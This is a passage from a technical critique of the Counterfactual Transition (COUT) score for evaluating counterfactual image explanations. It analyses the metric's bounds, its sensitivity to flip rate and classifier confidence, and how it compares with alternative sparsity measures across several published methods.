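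Four other pairs of areas in the two tables sum to more than 1, but only by 0.003 to 0.011. A slightly different way of averaging could explain these small excesses, and a misprint or outputs that were not probabilities could explain the larger one. These discrepancies don't call into question C3LT's large lead over the attack, CEM and CVE, but they do cast doubt on the one useful reversal.

### How the test treated CVE and failed edits

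CVE makes a few separate edits, so Khorram and Li recorded its outputs after each edit instead of after each batch of pixels. They did this to make the comparison fair, but it puts CVE at a disadvantage. As Goyal and colleagues define the method, the search stops as soon as the counterfactual class overtakes the query class, so the counterfactual class leads only at the final point. That point counts half, as does the starting point, where the counterfactual class trails by nearly 1. Even a successful search therefore can't score much above 0.

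Suppose a classifier has only two classes, and three edits raise the probability of the counterfactual class from 0.05 to 0.2, 0.4 and finally 0.6. With one step per edit, COUT is −0.38. Now suppose the edits cover three of 16 equal parts of the image, and the tester inserts all 16 parts in the usual way. The probability stays at 0.6 for the remaining 13 steps, and COUT rises to 0.09.

The usual calculation would probably not have moved CVE near the top, because only 23 percent of its digit images and 15 percent of its clothing images reached the intended class. These shares are surprisingly low for a method that searches until the class changes. One likely reason is that CVE replaces internal features, whereas the test is run on images. Khorram and Li describe CVE's counterfactuals as images with patches of pixels replaced, and a classifier may respond differently to pasted pixels than to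 pasted features.

CEM and CVE sometimes produced no counterfactual. Khorram and Li kept only the images for which every method generated one, so these failures don't count against either method. They must have kept some counterfactuals that missed the intended class, since CEM's validity on the digits is below one half. The exclusion may also have raised the scores of the other three methods, if the images on which CEM or CVE failed were difficult for them too.

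A later script, *compute_COUT.py*, scores counterfactuals of faces, road scenes and ImageNet photographs, and it selects images differently. It loads only originals that the classifier gets right, and takes their counterfactuals from two folders, CCF and ICF, apparently short for correct and incorrect counterfactuals. If so, the average includes counterfactuals that miss the intended class.

### Scores for simpler versions and for CycleGAN

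Khorram and Li also trained simpler versions of C3LT on the digits, adding one part of the training objective at a time.

| Training objective | COUT | Proximity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the counterfactual class | 0.897 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
| Also keep changes small and local | 0.935 | 0.076 | 0.998 |
| Also allow a return to the original | 0.943 | 0.069 | 0.998 |
| Also look like a real digit (full C3LT) | 0.948 | 0.072 | 0.999 |

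COUT rose most when training began to penalise large and scattered changes, as expected of a score sensitive to sparsity. However, the simplest version already scored 0.897 without that penalty. Its generator had learned to draw digits, so even an unrestrained edit probably left most of the black background unchanged. Moving to the full version raised COUT slightly but also increased the mean difference, so a higher COUT doesn't always come with a smaller mean difference.

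They also tested CycleGAN, a program that learns to translate images of one kind into another. CycleGAN doesn't use the classifier under study, so what that classifier relies on can't have shaped its pictures. It still scored 0.894 on the digits, with a validity of 0.988. A program that turns 4s into convincing 9s will do well on COUT with any classifier that recognises 9s and responds to the same strokes.

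Khorram and Li show the difference between the methods with a faulty classifier trained without any 9s. When C3LT tried to turn 4s into 9s for this classifier, the results were not recognisable digits, which reveals that the classifier had not learned what 9s look like. CycleGAN would still produce ordinary 9s. COUT should penalise CycleGAN in this case, because the faulty classifier's output for "9" would stay low however good the images were. When a classifier works well, a high COUT is much weaker evidence that the edit explains anything specific to that classifier.

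## What the Counterfactual Transition score says about sparsity

Sobieski and colleagues report COUT as their measure of sparsity. An edit tends to score higher when fewer of its pixels are enough to change the class. But the score also depends on how many edits succeed and how confident the classifier is about the finished images, so a higher COUT doesn't necessarily mean a sparser edit.

### Three ways to score 0.5

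Call the counterfactual class's probability minus the query class's probability the margin, so that COUT is the average margin over the transition. If the margin jumps from −m₀ to m₁ after a share s of the pixels, and the steps are many and small, then

COUT = −m₀s + m₁(1 − s)

For a classifier that is certain before and after the jump, this is the earlier formula, 1 − 2s. Three collections of edits to a two-class problem can then get the same score for different reasons:

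| Collection | Edits that change the class | Switch comes after | Final probability of the counterfactual class | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 100% | 25% of pixels | 1 | 0.50 |
| Hesitant | 100% | 5% of pixels | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Unreliable | 79% | 5% of pixels | 1 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the failed edits have no effect on the classifier and score −1 each. Readers can identify the unreliable collection by its flip rate, if the paper reports it. To distinguish the broad collection from the hesitant one, they would need the classifier's average confidence in the finished images, which the result tables of Jeanneret and colleagues and Sobieski and colleagues don't include.

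### A floor for small edits

Suppose an edit changes a fraction a of the pixels and leaves the others exactly as they were. The unchanged pixels have a difference of zero, so the tester inserts them last. Once the changed pixels are in, the image is identical to the counterfactual, and the margin keeps its final value for the remaining 1 − a of the axis. Before that point the margin can't be lower than −1. If the classifier ends up certain of the counterfactual class, then

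COUT ≥ −a + (1 − a) = 1 − 2a

The worst case is a classifier whose outputs don't change until the last changed pixel is in place. With 100 steps and an edit to 10 percent of the pixels, it scores 0.81, which is one step (0.01) above the floor of 0.80. If a batch mixes changed and unchanged pixels, the score can fall slightly below the floor.

When the final margin is m instead of 1, the same argument gives a lower and an upper limit:

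(1 − a)m − a ≤ COUT ≤ (1 − a)m + a

The gap between the limits is 2a, so the final margin almost fixes the score of a small edit. For example, after an edit to 1 percent of a zebra photograph, an ImageNet classifier might give "sorrel" 0.35, "zebra" 0.05 and each of the other classes less than 0.35. The edit is valid and very sparse, but its margin is only 0.30, so its COUT lies between 0.287 and 0.307. An edit to 30 percent of the photograph that leaves the classifier certain of "sorrel" scores higher, at least 0.40.

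If a small edit makes the classifier confident in the new class, its COUT must be high, but an edit with a high COUT need not be small. Suppose an edit to 5 percent of the pixels scores 0.90, and we add faint changes to all the other pixels that have no effect on the classifier. The faint changes rank last, so the score is still 0.90, although the edit now alters the whole image. COUT depends on how many of the most altered pixels are needed to change the class, which can be far fewer than the edit alters.

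All this assumes that the axis includes unchanged pixels. Khorram and Li label the axis as the share of steps completed and insert the pixels in batches, but they don't specify whether the batches include pixels that the edit left alone. Sobieski and colleagues don't specify this in their description of COUT either. If a tester skipped the unchanged pixels, the floor would disappear. An edit that worked only when complete would then score about −1, whether it changed 1 percent of the image or all of it.

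### Edits with a known area

Sobieski and colleagues limit each edit to a region fixed in advance, which makes their results a good test of the floor. To choose the region, their program computes a heatmap with integrated gradients, adds up the absolute values within small square cells, and keeps the highest cells until they cover the permitted area. The generative model can repaint only those cells. Flip rates are in brackets:

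| Editable area | Floor, 1 − 2a | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.74 (94.7%) | 0.92 (100%) | 0.92 (100%) |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.72 (97.4%) | 0.85 (99.9%) | 0.87 (100%) |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.70 (99.7%) | 0.79 (100%) | 0.82 (100%) |

Eight of the nine scores are above the floor. The exception, 0.74 for zebras and sorrels, is an average that includes the 5.3 percent of edits that failed. If each failed edit scored −1, the floor for that average would drop to 0.70, and any uncertainty about the finished images would lower it further.

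The table also suggests that the axis counts all pixels, not just the edited ones. The second and third rows differ only in the edited area, which grows by a factor of 1.5. For cheetahs and cougars, the score falls from 0.85 to 0.79. Under the simple formula, this means that the classifier switches after 10.5 percent of the pixels instead of 7.5 percent, an increase by a factor of 1.4. For the two cat breeds, the switch point also grows by a factor of about 1.4, from 6.5 to 9 percent. We would expect this if the axis counts all pixels and the classifier switches after a similar share of each edit. If the axis counted only edited pixels, the classifier would have to switch after a larger share of the larger edits, which is possible but has no obvious cause.

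For zebras and sorrels, tripling the edited area lowers the average score by only 0.04. Larger edits succeed more often, and five more successes in every hundred can raise the average by as much as 0.10, which offsets much of the drop caused by lower sparsity.

In another experiment, Sobieski and colleagues kept the editable area at 20 percent and compared 11 heatmap methods for choosing the region, on zebras and sorrels. COUT ranged from 0.50 with occlusion to 0.75 with plain gradients, and the flip rate ranged from 86.0 to 98.4 percent. The correlation between the two was 0.99, so with the area fixed, COUT gave almost the same information as the flip rate. COUT rose by about 0.02 for each extra percentage point of flips. That is the most that the extra flips alone could add, because a single edit's score can rise by at most 2, from −1 to 1. The classifier probably also became more confident,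 or switched sooner, with the methods that flipped it more often.

The score can also stay the same when the edited area is much larger. In another test, a segmentation program outlined the whole animal, and the generative model could repaint all of that region if it covered no more than 40 percent of the image. The region often covered close to 30 percent or more. The score for zebras and sorrels was 0.74, the same as with the 10 percent limit.

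One result is hard to reconcile with the others. When the regions were arbitrary shapes covering 10 to 20 percent of the image, zebras and sorrels scored 0.85, even though only 87.6 percent of the edits succeeded. Even if the failed edits averaged 0, the successful ones must have averaged about 0.97. With shapes covering 20 to 30 percent, the score was only 0.53, although more of the edits succeeded (92.2 percent). The paper treats these scores as similar to its other results, but the drop of 0.32 needs an explanation.

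Sobieski and colleagues also compare their method with unconstrained ones. On cheetahs and cougars, the latent diffusion method of Farid and colleagues changed the class every time but scored only 0.51, so failed edits can't explain the gap between it and the 0.92 scored by Sobieski and colleagues' method. Some of that gap follows from the 10 percent limit, which guarantees at least 0.80 for any confident flip. The limit is a sensible way to get sparse edits, but it means the high score mostly confirms that the edits stayed within the limit.

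The score depends little on realism. RePaint, an older inpainting program, repainted automatically chosen regions under the same guidance from the classifier, and the resulting zebra and sorrel images scored 0.77, higher than any of the three main settings. These images were much less realistic, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 63.8, against 8.0 for the main method with the 10 percent limit.

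### Faces, roads and animals

Jeanneret and colleagues ran two versions of their method, ACE, with different penalties for change. The ℓ1 version adds up the absolute changes, which favours leaving most pixels alone. The ℓ2 version is based on squared changes, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. They observed that ℓ1 produced sparser edits and ℓ2 broader ones. If COUT mainly measured sparsity, ℓ1 should score higher.

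The tests covered smiles and apparent age in two datasets of face photographs, the decision to drive on or slow down in two datasets of road scenes, and three pairs of animals. DiME is an earlier diffusion method by the same group.

| Task | ACE ℓ1 | ACE ℓ2 | DiME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, CelebA | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Age, CelebA | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Smile, CelebA HQ | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
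| Age, CelebA HQ | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Drive on or slow down, BDD-OIA | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Drive on or slow down, BDD100k | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Zebra and sorrel | −0.45 | −0.25 | |
| Cheetah and cougar | 0.02 | 0.12 | |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 0.25 | 0.34 | |

The ℓ1 version leads on only two of the nine tasks, but the two versions differed in more than the penalty. ACE makes a first version of the edit, divides its changes by the largest one, widens the changed areas, and restores everything below a threshold to the original. A lower threshold leaves a larger area open to change. On CelebA, where ℓ1 led, both versions used a threshold of 0.15. On the road scenes, ℓ1 used 0.05 and ℓ2 used 0.10, so the ℓ1 edits may not have been sparser there.

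Other evidence suggests that the ℓ1 edits were still smaller. On BDD100k, their FID to the original photographs was 1.02, against 1.56 for the other edits. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that untouched pixels dominate this comparison, which is usually a drawback but makes it useful here for judging the size of the edits. The ℓ1 images were also slightly more similar to the originals when compared using a separate network.

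Both versions succeeded on 99.9 percent of the BDD100k images, so failed edits can't explain why ℓ2 scored higher, but a difference in the classifier's confidence could. The edits are so small that their details are enlarged in the figures, and in some of them ACE has painted traffic-light colours onto buildings. If the edits covered 5 percent of a scene, the limits derived earlier would put the average final margin between 0.73 and 0.84 for ℓ1 and between 0.78 and 0.88 for ℓ2. These ranges overlap, but a slightly more confident classifier would be enough to produce the whole 0.04 difference in score.

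CelebA HQ is a clearer counterexample to reading COUT as a measure of sparsity. The ℓ2 version used the lower threshold (0.05 against 0.15 for age), so the penalty and the threshold both favoured broader edits. Its COUT was still 0.13 higher. Every version of ACE succeeded on at least 95 percent of images, so differences in success could account for at most 0.10 of that gap.

DiME's lead on CelebA HQ also looks like an effect of confidence. With its default settings, DiME changed the class of only 41 percent of the faces. Jeanneret and colleagues raised the weight of the classifier's signal until DiME changed 97 percent, which probably also raised the classifier's confidence in the new class. DiME's edited faces were much less similar to the originals than those of either ACE version, as measured by a face-recognition network.

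The negative scores for zebras and sorrels combine failed edits with weak successes. The ℓ2 version succeeded on 81 percent of images and averaged −0.25, so even if every failure scored −1, its successes averaged at most −0.08. The ℓ1 version succeeded on only 47 percent, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.18 for the average of its successes. The successful ℓ1 edits may therefore have scored higher than the successful ℓ2 edits, although ℓ1 has the lower overall score. These limits assume that the averages include failed edits, as they appear to in the later scoring script. Reporting COUT separately for successful edits would remove the uncertainty.

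### Large changes before important ones

COUT ranks pixels by how much their colours changed, which may not match their importance to the classifier. Suppose an edit alters two quarters of an image, one showing grass and the other an animal's coat. The grass changes colour strongly, with no effect on the classifier. The coat changes less, but this switches the classifier from certainty of one class to certainty of the other. The tester inserts the grass first, and with four steps the score is 0.25. If the coat had changed more than the grass, the tester would have inserted it first and the score would have been 0.75, with the same pixels altered and the same final classification.

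Turning a zebra into a sorrel may run into this problem. White stripes differ more from a brown coat than black stripes do, so the tester fills in the white stripes first. Partway through, the picture shows a brown animal with black stripes, which a classifier could well still label a zebra. This might be one reason zebras and sorrels had the lowest COUT of the three animal pairs for every method in Sobieski and colleagues' comparison. Another is that the classifier also relies on the surroundings. Some of ACE's edits from zebra to sorrel added a background resembling a stable, whereas a few stripes were enough to turn a horse into a zebra.

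A counterfactual image does not rank its pixels by importance, but it still scores lower if ranking them by colour change gives a poor order. With a heatmap, a poor order is an error in the explanation being tested, because the heatmap itself provides the ranking.

Strange intermediate images can instead raise the score. Suppose a classifier gives "zebra" a probability of 1 until half the pixels are pasted in, then gives "sorrel" a probability of 1. The score is 0. If the first few pasted pixels instead make the image so odd that the classifier gives a third class, such as "doormat", a probability of 1, the margin is 0 rather than −1 for the rest of the first half. The score rises to about 0.5, although the finished image and the point at which the classifier switches to "sorrel" are the same. Out-of-distribution images also distort heatmap scores, but here the error systematically favours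 edits that confuse the classifier when incomplete.

In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) describe a smoother transition, a learned path along which the whole image changes gradually from one class to another. They recorded the classifier's prediction at points along the path. In most of their examples, the prediction changed early, and the rest of the path made the new object look more plausible. The intermediate images also stayed close to the two end points rather than becoming degraded. A curve along such a path would avoid pasted edges, but it would measure how far the image has to move instead of how many pixels have to change.

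COUT also has a more basic limit, because an adversarial edit can score highly if it changes few pixels. In the 2022 experiment, the standard attack scored well below the best counterfactual methods, but it had altered most of the pixels. An attack that changed only 1 percent of the pixels and left the classifier certain of the wrong class would score at least 0.98, even though a person might just see a zebra with a few specks on it. A low score for a dense attack is therefore no evidence that COUT detects adversarial edits in general.

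### Other ways to measure a small edit

The simplest alternative is to count the changed pixels. Image generators often alter nearly every pixel slightly, so the count needs a threshold below which a change is ignored. Hoyer sparsity avoids the threshold by comparing two totals. For n pixels with changes d₁ to dₙ,

Hoyer sparsity = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

where L1 is the sum of the absolute changes and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. The value is 1 if a single pixel changed and 0 if all pixels changed by the same amount.

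Four edits to a grey image of 100 pixels show how the measures differ. Edits A and B make the classifier certain of the new class once their four most altered pixels are inserted. Edit C, an adversarial pattern, does the same once half of it is inserted. Edit D has no effect on the classifier. The Counterfactual Transition (COUT) score uses 100 steps.

| Edit | Pixels changed | Mean difference | Hoyer sparsity | COUT |
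|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: four pixels change by 0.5 | 4 | 0.020 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| B: the same, and the other 96 change by 0.01 | 100 | 0.030 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| C: every pixel changes by 0.02, up or down | 100 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.01 |
| D: four pixels change by 0.05 | 4 | 0.002 | 0.89 | −1 |

The mean difference doesn't separate A from C, and COUT doesn't separate A from B. The pixel count and Hoyer sparsity don't separate A from D, because neither uses the classifier. A low count or a high Hoyer value is useful only for edits already known to work. COUT includes the classifier's response, but mixes it with everything else that affects the score. Reporting the flip rate, final confidence and number of changed pixels separately would give a reader more information than COUT alone.

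For faces, researchers also count attributes. A separate network detects traits such as glasses or a beard in both images, and the score is the average number that changed. Making someone look older may alter most of the face but few attributes. Jeanneret and colleagues report this count, and it can be set against COUT for the two versions of ACE:

| Task | ℓ1: attributes changed | ℓ1: COUT | ℓ2: attributes changed | ℓ2: COUT |
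|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, CelebA | 2.94 | 0.78 | 2.77 | 0.62 |
| Age, CelebA | 3.20 | 0.72 | 2.94 | 0.56 |
| Smile, CelebA HQ | 1.56 | 0.55 | 1.87 | 0.59 |
| Age, CelebA HQ | 1.53 | 0.40 | 1.92 | 0.53 |

In all four rows, the version that changed fewer attributes has the lower COUT. Four comparisons are too few to establish a rule, and the attribute counts depend on the accuracy of the network that detects the attributes. But these results don't support using COUT as a stand-in for the number of changes a person would see. The attribute count has its own problems, so the same group proposed a corrected score. On CelebA HQ, the corrected score reverses the order of the two versions for both smile and age.

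Some measures compare images by a neural network's internal features instead of by their pixels. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) uses one called counterfactual latent divergence, a distance between images in a network's latent space, to test whether an edit changes only the attribute it was meant to change. A good edit is far enough from the original class, but not as far as other real images of the new class are. The measure doesn't show where in the image the changes are.

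Sevellec and colleagues measure closeness to the source with the FID between the edited images and the original class, and don't report COUT. On CIFAR-10, their method scored 117.03 and Khorram and Li's C3LT scored 153.41, where lower is closer. FID compares two whole sets of images, so it would stay the same if every edited image were paired with the wrong original, even though none of those pairs would be a useful explanation. They left out the recent method MaskDiME because it restricts edits to a small region, while in their setting the change might need to affect the whole image. Sparsity is not always desirable, since turning a frog into a ship by changing only a few pixels would most likely produce an adversarial image.

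Pixel distances can favour such images. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) compared five methods on photographs of animal faces. REVISE had the smallest ℓ2 pixel distance, at 0.73 against 1.14 for their own method, PCG. When they instead measured distance with the features of a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, REVISE's edits were far from the originals, at 2.70, and PCG's were close, at 0.31. REVISE changed the classifier's decision in 98 percent of cases, but its edits were on average nearer to training images of other classes than to those of the intended class. PCG's lead on the feature distance is expected because it was built to keep this kind of distance small, although the measurement used a different network from the one used to build PCG.

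### A different formula with the same name

Zaher and colleagues also report a score called COUT, but they compute it without a perturbation curve. They use only the original and the finished image. The score divides the change in the target class's logit by the change in the features that feed the classifier's last layer:

COUT = Δf / (‖Δh‖ + ε)

Here Δf is the rise in the target logit, ‖Δh‖ is the length of the change in the features, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A higher value is meant to indicate that the edit raised the classifier's confidence in the target class with a small, concentrated change in the features.

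They give two reasons for the new formula. First, pixel curves can look favourable even when an edit exploits the classifier's adversarial weaknesses, whereas features are closer to what the classifier bases its decision on. Second, their method works with features and latent codes rather than masks over pixels, so a score defined on features fits it better and needs far fewer classifier runs. On the animal faces, PCG scored 0.43 and the four other methods scored between 0.09 and 0.25.

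The new score doesn't measure sparsity either. In a network such as VGG-19, the last layer is linear, so the change in the target logit is Δf = w · Δh, where w is the list of weights for the target class. Leaving out ε, the score becomes

COUT = ‖w‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the feature change and w. The length of the change cancels out, and so does any advantage from changing few features. Take two features with weights 3 and 4. Changing only the first gives a score of 3, and changing only the second gives 4. Changing both in the proportion 3 to 4 gives 5, the highest possible score. An edit therefore does best by moving the features in exactly the direction that raises the target logit fastest, however many features that involves.

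An adversarial attack on the logit could move the features in nearly that direction too. Zaher and colleagues accept that the score doesn't test for this and use separate measures, including the comparison with nearby training images.

The formula also leaves out the query class. If an edit raises the logits of both classes in a two-class problem by 2, the probabilities don't change, so the edit counts as a failure under the original COUT but gets a positive score under the new formula. Like the heatmap tests that COUT was meant to improve on, the new score tracks only one class, in this case the target.

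The original COUT always lies between −1 and 1, but the new one has a maximum of ‖w‖, which depends on the network. Multiplying all the features by 10 and dividing the last layer's weights by 10 leaves the classifier's outputs and the original COUT unchanged, but reduces the new one to a tenth of its value. So PCG's 0.43 can be compared with the other scores for the same classifier, but not with the 0.92 that Sobieski and colleagues report for cheetahs and cougars.
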